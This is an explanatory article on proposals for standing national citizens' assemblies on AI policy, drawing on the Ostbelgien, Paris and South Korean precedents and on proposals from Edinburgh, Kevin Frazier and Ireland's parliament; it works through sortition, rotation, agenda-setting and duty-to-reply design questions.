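# Standing national citizens' assemblies on AI policy

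## What a standing assembly on AI would be, and who proposes one

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who study a public question, discuss it over weeks or months and recommend what a government should do. Governments have used assemblies on abortion, climate change, drugs and city planning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes permanent ones. Most assemblies take a single question, report and dissolve. A standing assembly keeps its mandate after the first report, and new members replace the old ones over time.

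A standing national assembly on artificial intelligence would be a body of that second kind, with AI as its subject and a national government as its main audience. As of December 2026, no country appears to run one. A few people and institutions have proposed something similar, mostly in outline, and their proposals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### From invitation to recommendations

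A government or parliament usually commissions an assembly. In Ireland, probably the country best known for the method, the government decides to establish one, and both houses of parliament pass resolutions that set its terms of reference, including the questions. An answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, describes this procedure for a planned assembly on education (Oireachtas, 2024). The assembly then works independently of the government, although civil servants in the prime minister's department staff its secretariat.

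Organisers next write to a large random sample of residents, few of whom reply. The organisers then draw the members from those who reply, using a second lottery with quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Filling a public body by lottery is called sortition, and a lottery with quotas is called stratified selection.

The members hear from and question experts, officials, campaigners and people affected by the issue. They work through the trade-offs in small groups with trained facilitators, then draft recommendations and vote on them, often with a threshold well above half. *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) includes "ample time" in its description of an assembly, because members need it to become informed and find common ground. The report goes to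 whoever commissioned it. Some governments accept a duty to reply publicly, but very few promise to follow the recommendations.

### A worked lottery

The second lottery matters because volunteers differ from the population. In an invented example, organisers want 100 members and send 30,000 invitations, and 4% of recipients accept, which gives 1,200 volunteers. Graduates make up 35% of the population but 60% of the volunteers. If the people invited mirror the population, the numbers are as follows.

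| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,500 | 19,500 |
| Volunteered | 720 (6.9%) | 480 (2.5%) |
| Expected seats, plain draw | 60 | 40 |
| Seats with an education quota | 35 | 65 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat under the quota | 4.9% | 13.5% |

If 100 members are drawn at random from 1,200 volunteers, 720 of them graduates, each volunteer has about an 8.3% chance of selection and the assembly has roughly 60 graduates. The quota limits graduates to 35 seats. This gives a graduate volunteer about a 4.9% chance (35 in 720) and a non-graduate about a 13.5% chance (65 in 480), nearly three times as high.

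Graduates and non-graduates who received a letter have the same one-in-300 chance of a seat, since 35 of the 10,500 invited graduates get one and 65 of the 19,500 invited non-graduates do. The quota makes up for the gap in willingness between the two groups by giving willing graduates a lower chance of a seat than willing non-graduates.

Balancing the assembly by education can't change which non-graduates came forward. The 65 non-graduate members come from the 2.5% who said yes, and they may differ from the other 97.5% in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose a fifth of residents, spread evenly across education levels, distrust government so much that they throw the invitation letter away. The assembly will have the right number of graduates but no members from that fifth. On AI the worry is fairly concrete, because people who already use the technology or fear for their jobs seem more likely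 to give up their weekends to discuss it.

Organisers can ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and set a quota on the answers, which helps make the assembly more representative on that one attitude. But it still leaves out people who share the attitude and never reply to letters. Each extra quota also divides the volunteers into smaller groups, until some combinations of traits have nobody in them. Critics of sortition emphasise these limits.

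### What changes when the assembly stays

Irish practice shows the one-off pattern. A parliamentary answer in May 2024 listed three citizens' assemblies as "completed" (Oireachtas, 2024). Government departments were drafting responses to two, on Dublin and on biodiversity loss, and a parliamentary committee was about to take up the third, on drugs. By that stage a one-off assembly has disbanded, and its members have no mandate to judge the responses or to revise their advice when circumstances change.

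Chwalisz helped design the first permanent citizens' assemblies, in Paris, Brussels and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. None of them has AI as its sole subject. A standing assembly would suit AI mostly because it could return to a question as the technology changes. For example, an assembly might spend a spring on AI tutors in schools, and the ministry might answer a year later, when the products and how pupils use them have both changed. A one-off assembly would not be there to update its advice.

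Unlike a one-off assembly, a standing assembly needs someone to organise rotation (the scheduled replacement of members) and agenda-setting (deciding which questions the assembly considers). Each new intake also starts without the knowledge that the last one built up. The British proposal leaves these matters open, so it is reasonable to call it a statement of intent more than a design.

### The University of Edinburgh's proposal

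In May 2026 the University of Edinburgh published the most direct call for a standing national assembly on AI, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future*. It recommends a "standing citizens' assembly on AI and society" with lasting funding, and proposes that the university help run it. The recommendation is addressed to the UK Government rather than the Scottish Government.

The proposal came out of a one-day event on 26 March 2026, when the university brought together 99 people from central and local government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. They sat at thirteen tables and heard short expert talks on infrastructure, AI adoption, and ethics and governance. Each table wrote three policy actions on cards, and facilitators grouped the cards on a wall to see where the tables agreed. Several tables separately proposed a standing assembly,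 which the university calls the most significant finding of the day.

The 99 participants were invited stakeholders, and the university calls the event a "stakeholder assembly". Their agreement shows that people who work in or near public policy like the idea, but it is little evidence of what a random sample of residents would think. The university also presents the recommendations as its own, shaped by the discussions, so the suggestion that Edinburgh should be the partner comes from an interested party. The university does have relevant expertise, because Oliver Escobar, who designed the day, is a professor there and works on this kind of process.

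The proposal specifies little about the assembly beyond permanence and funding. It includes a continuing role for the people most affected by AI decisions, including children, but doesn't set the number of members, their term of office, a method for choosing questions or a duty to reply. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites in support a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 60% of UK adults felt that they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The complaint is real, but an assembly may not resolve it, because a hundred or so people would gain a say and everybody else would have to feel represented by them.

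### Frazier's Constitution Council

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a much more definite scheme in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). He calls for a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States, whose members would have some power. A model constitution is a document setting out the values and rules that a developer trains an AI model to follow; Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is the best-known example. Small teams inside companies write these documents, and Frazier thinks the public should have some control over them.

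The Council would have 100 members, chosen at random to be representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted to them, rather than write their own. The leading AI companies and research organisations could submit candidate constitutions, as could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would check the candidate constitutions for gaps and undue risks. It could also reconvene the Council if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate. Each later Council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions it inherited.

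A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions. It could refuse and give up the contracts, and it could sell models with other constitutions to everyone else. Frazier expects few companies to refuse, and expects large firms and other buyers to start preferring the approved models too.

The Council members' choice would itself become a purchasing standard, whereas an ordinary assembly makes recommendations and a minister decides. But the Council's mandate would be very narrow. It would not cover jobs, schools, data centres or policing, except where a constitution touched on them.

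The members may also have less power than they appear to. Companies are likely to write many of the candidate documents, and government and industry experts would compile the briefing material. A company can adopt whichever of the three approved constitutions constrains it least, so the weakest may set the effective standard. Frazier offers the scheme as a sketch and concedes that it may have fatal flaws. He also thinks Congress is too distrusted and too short of capacity to do this job itself, yet a binding version would probably need Congress to pass a law.

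### Ireland's assembly

The proposal with the most political backing comes from Ireland, though it is probably not for a standing body. In December 2025 the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a cross-party group, recommended a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) summarises the assembly's purpose as public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics. The committee repeated the call in its second interim report on 9 June 2026.

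The evidence is circumstantial, but it all suggests that this assembly would be a one-off. Irish assemblies get their questions from a particular set of resolutions and finish when they report. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argues for the new assembly by citing what earlier ones achieved, and asks for "a similar process". RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI* reports that the committee recommended making itself permanent, alongside its recommendation for the assembly, so elected politicians would provide the continuity.

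The government has welcomed the idea of an assembly. When the Dáil, the lower house, debated the first report on 26 February 2026, the committee's chair restated the recommendation and an opposition member from Sinn Féin backed it. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said that she took on board the recommendation and the thinking behind "a civic open discussion", and added, "That is a really good idea." But the transcript contains no commitment to an assembly and no date for one (Oireachtas, 2026).

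A week after the second report, the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, took twenty grouped questions on the national AI strategy. He proposed a forum on AI at work for government, unions and employers, and agreed that young people should have a say on AI (Oireachtas, 2026). He did not mention a citizens' assembly, but that means little because the deputies who spoke didn't either, including the committee's own chair, who talked about a social media ban for under-16s. As of mid-June 2026, the government had neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. Even if it accepts, an assembly might not follow. An earlier programme for government formally committed to the education assembly, yet in May 2024 a deputy was still asking when it would start.

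In late 2024, a patients' organisation in Ireland ran a 24-person citizens' jury on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

| Proposal | Mandate | Members | Term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing assembly on AI and society (UK) | AI and society in general | Not specified | Permanent body; members' terms not specified | Presumably advice; no duty to reply |
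| People's AI Constitution Council (US) | Choosing three model constitutions | 100 | Two years | Sets a condition for federal contracts |
| Assembly on AI, Digitalisation and Technology (Ireland) | AI policy and ethics | For government and parliament to set | Probably one-off | Advice |

### Local, national or global

All of these proposals are based on the view that the nation is the natural unit for an assembly, which several of the people who have thought hardest about assemblies and AI do not share.

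Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, and Stefaan Verhulst co-founded the GovLab, a research group on governance. They wrote their paper to oppose proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI. Their main objection is that no global public authority has the power to enforce such an assembly's recommendations. They cite an earlier global assembly on climate, which produced a declaration with seven high-level, one-sentence statements. They find it hard to point to any concrete effect beyond the participants' experience.

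They would put the money into local and regional assemblies instead. They argue that AI in a hospital or a school raises different problems in different places, and that people trust a process more when they can see and influence it. They also want assemblies for EU policy, either EU-wide or as a series of national assemblies on a common question. They accept that a local or regional assembly might shape national policy, but they do not propose a standing national assembly on AI, and DemocracyNext does not seem to have proposed one elsewhere. On its AI governance page, the organisation supports sortition and deliberation in general terms, but it sets out no national scheme and says it has no active project on the subject.

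Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, has argued for several years that citizens should help govern AI globally. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) was an early call for randomly chosen citizens to take part. Landemore's fullest plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), would begin by consulting hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use, which could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People from around the world would then test and correct the draft in an online deliberation. The last and slowest stage would be local and national citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. Their results would feed into a concluding global assembly with the authority to ratify, amend or replace the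 earlier text.

National assemblies would contribute to a global process under this plan, but the plan doesn't require them to continue afterwards. Landemore explicitly wants only Meta's series of online user forums to become a "standing global institution".

She concedes most of what Verhulst and Chwalisz say about enforcement. The finished text would not be enforceable in court. If it worked, it would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments both invoke and violate. She adds that countries that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. But governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, so the proposal would still lack enforcement authority of its own.

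In September Landemore offered a different argument, which doesn't depend on enforcement in the same way. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the race between AI developers to a stag hunt. In this game the hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to take a hare. Everybody prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others. If the AI race works this way, nobody needs to force the players to slow down, but each of them needs assurance that the rest are slowing down too. Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance requires inspection of the companies' systems and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge by thresholds that the companies define, won't convince a rival government,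 so Landemore and Tang call for an assembly independent of both companies and states.

The argument depends largely on whether the race is a stag hunt. If Washington or Beijing values a decisive lead more than a shared slowdown, it will defect even when it fully trusts the other side, and a credible witness won't change that. If the comparison does hold, it counts against using a national assembly for this purpose, since Beijing has little reason to believe a panel of Americans about American companies.

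The two camps are partly answering different questions. Whether a school should use AI tutors is a local matter, but how fast the leading companies should build more powerful models plainly isn't. Much AI policy falls between the two, in national law, public spending and procurement. There the enforcement argument favours a national assembly, because a national government can act on what its citizens recommend.

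How much an assembly could act on depends on the country. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, so an Irish assembly could not rewrite the central rules and would have to concentrate on how Ireland enforces them and uses AI in its public services. A British assembly could consider all of domestic AI law, though many of the companies it wanted to influence would be American.

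## Making an assembly permanent: members, agenda and the duty to reply

Before inviting members to a standing AI assembly, a government would have to decide what law the assembly rests on, how long members serve, who chooses the questions, who runs the office and what ministers owe the members in return. Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels have had to make these choices for their own permanent assemblies, and South Korea has had to make them since May 2026. Ostbelgien's assembly is by far the best documented, so much of what is known about running a permanent assembly comes from a region of 70,000 to 80,000 people.

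| Assembly | Subject | Founded by | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien (2019) | Anything within the region's powers | Decree of the regional parliament | Council of 24, plus a new assembly for each question |
| Paris (2021) | City policy | City council | 100 residents |
| Brussels (2023) | Climate | Regional government | A new group for each round |
| South Korea (2026) | Climate | National law | 200 (20 planning members and 180 others) |

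### The founding law

Ostbelgien's parliament created its Permanent Citizens' Dialogue in February 2019 by decree, which has the force of law there. The Dialogue's 24-member Citizens' Council chooses the topics and checks what politicians do with the results. For each topic, the Council convenes a separate citizens' assembly, usually of 25 to 50 people, which hears evidence, writes recommendations and dissolves. The Council's members are former assembly members. A parliamentary employee called the permanent secretary picks them at random, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model*.

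The decree makes the process mandatory, so a new majority could end it only by repealing the decree. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have followed the project since its conception, credit the decree with securing the Dialogue's existence beyond the next elections. They are less sure that the equivalents in Brussels and Wallonia have the same protection.

South Korea has gone further and established a national citizens' assembly in law. Its parliament amended the country's framework act on carbon neutrality in April 2026, and the Climate Citizens' Assembly held its inaugural ceremony on 16 May. In October the country's climate ambassador, Kang Kum-sil, called it a standing national institution run under law and hoped other countries would see it as a model (김, 2026, *강금실 글로벌기후환경대사 “한국 기후시민회의, 세계 기후대응의 새 모델”*). The assembly is the closest precedent for a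 national one on AI because it is permanent and has one subject. But the amended act was not due to take effect until October, so the first members seem to have done much of their work before it was in force.

Ostbelgien's assembly belongs to parliament, while South Korea's sits under the National Climate Crisis Response Committee, a presidential body. In *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, Escobar and Elstub (2026) argue for parliaments because clear procedural rules protect an assembly from tokenism and neglect. One of their four designs for the UK's legislatures is a standing citizen council that works alongside assemblies on particular themes, much as in Ostbelgien. Both advocate citizens' assemblies, and Escobar is the professor who designed the Edinburgh event. Still, their argument seems right for AI. Governments are large buyers and promoters of the technology as well as its regulators,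 so an assembly inside the executive would be advising the people whose plans it ought to question.

### Terms and rotation

In Ostbelgien, a third of the Council leaves after each assembly. Velghe and colleagues report that healthy turnover took some time to develop, partly because the pandemic made attendance harder. Each assembly is convened for a single question, so its members don't rotate. Paris has one body, whose members serve for about a year before a new group replaces them. Brussels draws new members for each round of its climate assembly, and some members from the previous round stay involved to follow up that round's recommendations.

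A national AI assembly could also be a single body with staggered terms. In a hypothetical example, 99 members serve 18 months each, and 33 of them leave every six months. A question about AI in hiring opens just after a rotation and takes nine months. One rotation falls at month six, so 66 of the members who began the question are still there at the end, and the 33 new members have missed six months of evidence. If the question opens four months later, two rotations fall within it, and only 33 of the members who began it stay to the end.

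Somebody then has to decide whether the newcomers may vote on the hiring question. If they can't, a third of the assembly has no say in its recommendations. If they can, they need a catch-up course, and whoever writes it gains a lot of influence over their votes.

Replacing all the members at once, every 18 months, avoids this problem. Each term has time for two nine-month questions, and all 99 members hear all the evidence on both. Both schemes bring in an average of 66 new members a year. The drawback of replacing everyone at once is that when a new term starts, no member remembers what the assembly asked for last time or whether the minister answered.

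Ostbelgien's split between Council and assembly avoids most of this trade-off. A new group takes up each question and stays together to the end, while the Council keeps the institutional memory. But this makes the Council less representative. Its members have volunteered twice, once for an assembly and again for the follow-up, so they are probably more interested in politics than the average resident, and perhaps more than the average assembly member.

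### Who sets the agenda

Under the original decree, the public, Council members and parliamentary groups could all propose topics. For the first round, in 2019, the Council decided to consider only proposals from the public, and it received 23. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) reports that the Council discarded ten, either because the region had no power over the matter or because the proposal concerned one place or one person's experience. The other 13 went to the public for signatures. Only two, on care workers and inclusive education, reached the threshold of 100, and they became the subjects of the first two assemblies.

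A hundred signatures is not many, even in a region this small, but topics so rarely reached that number that parliament later abolished the threshold. Parliament also now requires the Council to take at least one topic from the Bureau of Parliament, where the political groups settle the parliamentary agenda. Velghe and colleagues see the case for this, since citizens can then give advice before politicians decide, but they want researchers to monitor how much control parliament acquires.

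Deciding who sets the agenda is hard for any standing assembly. Politicians can easily ignore advice on a subject that no minister is working on, which is a reason to let them propose topics. But a government that controls the whole list can keep the assembly busy with harmless questions. Reserving some topics for each side, as Ostbelgien now does, is a reasonable compromise as long as the citizens' share is larger.

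Anyone who verifies their identity can use a permanent website to propose topics for South Korea's Citizens' Climate Assembly, and a citizens' panel reviews the proposals (Lee, 2026, *Presidential climate body opens public agenda submissions for Citizens' Climate Assembly*). The presidential committee offered a prize draw for people who submitted ideas by the end of June, which suggests that it didn't expect a large number of proposals.

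### The office and the budget

Ostbelgien's permanent secretary manages the budget, convenes the assemblies, supplies them with information and chooses an outside moderator. Carnegie UK says the secretary also invites the experts, but according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, the assembly members choose them. Whoever chooses the experts can steer an assembly, so the founding rules should probably specify who does. Neither Carnegie UK nor Velghe and colleagues give a figure for the budget, which leaves little basis for estimating the cost of a national version.

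Staff time limited the assemblies more than expected. Parliament originally intended to hold between one and three a year, but the secretariat and the Council struggled to follow up several sets of recommendations at once. This work overloaded them more than holding new meetings did, so parliament amended the decree to provide for five assemblies in each legislative term, or about one a year.

Members of the early assemblies were also poorly briefed. Gebauer and colleagues, who observed the meetings, found that nobody had told members which powers the region had or which policies already existed. The organisers had kept politicians and officials almost entirely out of the process until the recommendations were finished. This protected the members' independence but led them to recommend several things the region was already doing or had no power to do. The Council has since introduced an information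 booklet and larger assemblies.

### One recommendation's path through parliament

Under the decree, parliament and government must discuss each assembly's recommendations at three public meetings. Members present their proposals at the first. At the second, four to six weeks later, politicians respond and say what they might carry out. The final result is reported at the third, a year after that. The politicians don't have to accept any recommendation, but they must publicly justify every refusal.

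The first assembly, on care, began in March 2020, stopped after one session because of the pandemic and resumed in September. Its members heard from nurses, carers, care home managers and teachers at the local nursing school. Some of them admired the German system, in which trainees earn a wage and don't need a university course. The assembly's first recommendation was to let pupils train as care assistants from their tenth year of school, as they can in Germany.

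Parliament and government replied that Ostbelgien could not act without consulting Belgium's Flemish and French-speaking Communities, and that the change might lower the quality of training. They offered instead to reduce the barriers for students who already had vocational training in care. The final justifications came in spring 2022, about two years after the assembly first met. Gebauer and colleagues class this outcome as partial support with major changes, which seems generous because the members had asked for a new way for teenagers to enter the profession, and the offer only made entry easier for people already on their way in.

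The second recommendation, to cut the cost of training, did better. The region set up scholarships for occupations short of staff, including nursing, and graduates who practise elsewhere must repay the money.

### The wider record

Gebauer and colleagues sorted all 45 recommendations from the first two assemblies by the response they received.

| Response | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
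| Full support | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Partial support, minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Partial support, major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **14** | **31** | **45** |

Politicians supported 26 of the 45, but only 15 unchanged or nearly unchanged. The second assembly did worse, for reasons that had little to do with politicians. The pandemic interrupted it several times, some of its subgroups lost members, and those who stayed didn't like to delete their colleagues' half-finished ideas. The table records only political support, because Gebauer and colleagues thought it was too early to judge implementation.

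Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, gives a later and more favourable count. It reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, whole or modified, and then implemented them or reflected them in its decisions. Twenty of these came from the assembly on affordable housing and seven from the one on care. The group doesn't say how many recommendations the four assemblies made in total, so readers can't calculate a success rate. "Reflected" is also a broad term. The group's list of results includes an average pay rise of around 12% for care workers, which a government facing a shortage of carers might well have granted anyway.

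Ostbelgien had convened six assemblies by January 2025. It convenes about one a year, so it has probably held one or two more since, but neither count includes their results. The fourth assembly, on digitalisation, came closest to AI. In March 2024 the government presented the assembly's members with a digital strategy that included several of their ideas, such as information events for parents and services that older people can use.

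Carnegie UK gives an example of the Dialogue returning to a subject. One assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

The Council has also become more active than the decree provides for. The decree entitles it to written updates on implementation, but its representatives also meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, so they can object if a politician has misunderstood a proposal. Velghe and colleagues think citizens feel that the process is theirs mainly because the Council controls the topics and follow-up.

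### A vote in Paris, a promise in Seoul

Paris goes beyond a duty to reply by letting its assembly prepare a citizens' bill, which the city council then debates and votes on. The first bill dealt with homelessness. Members drafted it with councillors and city officials, and the council adopted it in July 2024. A council can evade a proposal more easily in a written reply than in a vote. Joint drafting also gave members early access to the kind of practical knowledge that Ostbelgien's first assemblies lacked, although it gave officials a chance to soften the text before the vote. It is much harder to establish how much of the bill the city has since carried out than to confirm that it passed.

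South Korea's act asks the government only to "endeavour" to reflect the assembly's recommendations as far as possible, and creates no duty to monitor them, according to the Korea Climate Citizens' Assembly Moderator Archive's *Implementation Monitoring*. One of the assembly's moderators runs the archive privately, so it is informed but not official.

A draft decree published in June would add a deadline. Herald Corp, a South Korean news publisher, reported that the presidential committee would deliberate on the assembly's proposals and adopt them, and that government agencies would then have three months to tell the committee how they had incorporated them. The amended act was due to take effect in October, but it is unclear whether the deadline is in force, because there seems to be no public confirmation that the government adopted the decree in this form. Even if it did, the agencies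 would report to a presidential committee, whereas Ostbelgien's politicians have to explain themselves to the citizens in person and in public.

The draft would also allow 100 to 300 members and give young people more seats than their share of the population, because they will live with the consequences in 2050. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to AI.

The assembly does not appear to have published final recommendations yet. At its fifth session, in late August, the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, promised to actively reflect the citizens' conclusions in policy, according to 이데일리's *한성숙 총리 "기후정책에 시민 논의 적극 반영"* (2026). Such promises have a poor history. According to the archive, Emmanuel Macron undertook to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but several of the 149 were later diluted or dropped. The Korean assembly's topics include who should monitor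 its recommendations and whether the government should have to explain publicly why it has not carried one out.

### What would carry over to a national AI assembly

A random sample of 100 people represents the UK's 69 million about as well as it represents Ostbelgien's 75,000, and the problems with volunteers are the same in both places. But a national assembly would be less familiar to the public. If each of Ostbelgien's first six assemblies had between 25 and 50 members, then 150 to 300 people have taken part, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the population, and many residents probably know one of them. The UK would have to put roughly 140,000 to 280,000 people through an assembly to reach the same share. Most people would only hear about a national assembly from the news.

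The Council's easy access to ministers would also be difficult to reproduce. In a small region, a few citizens can arrange a meeting with the responsible minister and the committee chair. A national assembly would need formal rights in place of that access, such as a right to demand documents and a guaranteed hearing in parliament, as well as staff to chase departments. Ostbelgien's two bodies would be worth copying too, because someone has to keep pressing departments for answers once the members who wrote the recommendations have left.

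Paris is a less useful guide for a national AI assembly than its bill suggests, because a city council can pass a text and instruct its own services to carry it out, while a national government has no such control over foreign AI companies or EU rules. Ostbelgien's care assembly had a similar problem when it made a request that needed the agreement of Belgium's other Communities. An AI assembly would need a clear briefing on the government's actual powers before it started, or the government would have to reply to many of its recommendations that it lacks the power to carry them out.

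Ostbelgien's follow-up takes more than a year from the first public meeting to the last, which is tolerable for a topic like training nurses but slow for AI. A national body would do better with a first public answer within about three months and a progress report after a year.

South Korea shows that a national government can set up a permanent assembly on a single technical subject, but it has not used the same model for AI. In September a different presidential committee announced that 200 citizens would discuss what a "basic society" should look like as AI changes jobs, income and welfare, with policy proposals to follow in November (Financial News, *Committee for Basic Society Launches Public Deliberation*, 2026). That exercise appears to be a one-off.

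## Choosing AI questions and deliberating on them

Citizens' assemblies suit some AI decisions much better than others. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) sorts these decisions into four tasks. Members are well placed to say what society values and how much risk it should accept in return. They can also judge afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. They shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, because that takes specialists, speed and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Emergency responses are also too urgent for them, but they can set limits on those responses in advance.

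For example, an assembly might decide that officials may shut down a public AI service for up to 72 hours without a court order, as long as they publish their reasons within a month. In a crisis the officials would act at once within those limits, and a later assembly would check whether they had kept to them.

Xiyue's essay is an argument rather than a study. Its main example is the French climate convention, which dealt with a danger scientists broadly agreed on, whereas AI researchers often disagree about the dangers of AI.

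### A model with disputed risks

Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. One evaluator puts the chance of a serious attack at 1% a year, and another, equally qualified, puts it at 0.01%. Assembly members can't work out who is right, and some of the evidence is too sensitive to show them. But they could have decided beforehand that 0.2% a year is the most risk society should accept from such a model.

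Even with a limit set, somebody still has to combine the two estimates into one. The regulator refuses the model if the combined estimate is the higher figure (1%) or the simple average (about 0.5%). It permits the model if the combined estimate is the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which is 0.1%. The choice of method determines how cautious the country will be, even though it looks like a question for statisticians.

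So values and technical judgement are harder to separate than the essay suggests. Its division of labour still seems right, provided the assembly sets the rule for handling disagreement between evaluators as well as the limit. Members might decide that only vetted users get the model while evaluators disagree this much, and a regulator would apply that rule. If members voted on the model itself, they would mostly be choosing the expert who came across better. Landemore's global assembly, which would set the pace of frontier AI, would constantly face this difficulty.

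### Narrowing the question

"How should AI be governed?" is a poor question for an assembly because no single institution could act on the answer. The proposed Irish assembly has a question nearly as broad. According to Fine Gael, it would consider how the country should deal with AI's transformation of every sector.

A question is better if it names an institution that can act, as in "How should the government use AI in its own services?" That question still covers both hospital scans and telephone helplines. Choosing one service narrows it to "How should the benefits agency use AI?", and choosing the decision that can hurt people most gives "When may a public agency use AI to refuse a benefit?" Different answers to this last question would lead to different rules, any of which a minister could adopt. People will also still care about wrongful refusals after the agency replaces its software.

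In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies give another reason to be specific: people's views depend on the setting. They write that predictive policing may be acceptable when it sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, but not when it increases stop-and-search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. An assembly on "AI in policing" could easily miss this difference.

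For the benefits question, members would need to know, for each type of claimant, how many claims the agency refuses, how many refusals are overturned on appeal, and how often officials and the software each make mistakes. They should hear from someone who lost a benefit in error, a caseworker, a welfare adviser, an appeal judge, an auditor and the software's supplier. They also need real options to choose from. The agency could keep AI out of refusals altogether, let it approve claims but never refuse them, have officials check every refusal the software proposes, or let the software refuse claims by itself and rely on appeals to correct errors.

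In an invented example, 100,000 people apply and 20,000 of them don't qualify. The software refuses all 20,000, but it also refuses 2% of the 80,000 who do qualify, which is 1,600 people. If 40% of those appeal and win, 960 people don't get the money they are owed. If officials check every refusal first and catch half of the mistakes, that figure falls to 480. But checking all 21,600 refusals at half an hour each takes 10,800 hours, or 22.5 hours of staff time for each extra person who gets their money.

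No expert can tell the members whether that is worth paying for. But experts can say whether officials really would catch half of the mistakes or would just approve whatever the software proposed, and the answer might well change the members' minds.

### Three deliberations on AI

| | UK People's Panel (2023) | Belgian EU presidency panel (2024) | Snohomish County assembly (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
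| Sponsor | Connected by Data, a campaign group, with outside support | Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU | County council; five foundations paid |
| Selection | Random, balanced on traits including familiarity with AI | 16,200 invitations, over 1,000 volunteers, stratified lottery | 15,000 letters, then a random representative draw |
| Size | 11 | 60 | 40 selected, 29 at the final vote |
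| Time | Four days | Three weekends | About 40 hours over three weekends |
| Question | What to make of the AI Safety Summit, and how to involve the public | Open: Europe's vision for AI | How should the county government use AI? |
| Recommendations | Seven | Conclusions for presentation in May 2024 | 35 |
| Official response | None apparent | No formal reply apparent | Council received them; no law apparent by early December 2026 |

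The People's Panel on AI met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The firm HVM facilitated it, and HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) lists the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the panel's supporters. Members went to public events around the summit, questioned experts and tried out AI tools.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) sets out the panel's seven recommendations in full. Most were broad, such as a global governing body for AI and training for workers, perhaps funded by employers. A more specific idea was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would stay private until something went wrong. An assembly that reviewed an institution's conduct would need records of this kind. Members also asked for the panel to continue. Google, Mozilla and the trade body TechUK were among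 those who responded at the closing event, but Davies records no reply from the government.

The panel continued for a while. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), members met monthly on Zoom and spoke at conferences, but the organisation had committed staff time only until the end of March 2024 and was looking for sponsors. Connected by Data later convened a new advisory panel of citizens for a research programme, Public Voices in AI. It is also the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) now has an advisory panel on responsible AI, chaired by Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data. Its members are experts and stakeholders, so residents drawn by lot have not gained a similar official role.

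The Belgian panel was larger and had an open brief. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that a third of its members were aged 16 to 24, because AI will affect the young most. At their first meeting, the members chose six themes, from health to defence. The panel met for six days in all, which left about a day for each theme.

The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the main European law on its subject. The European Parliament held its final debate on the Act a few weeks after the panel first met, before the panel had finished. The organisers had a longer-term aim. One of them, Maarten Demarsin, said the panel would be a success if its findings fed into the EU's strategic agenda on AI or if a later presidency held an assembly of its own. Without a formal reply, it is hard to tell whether the findings had any effect.

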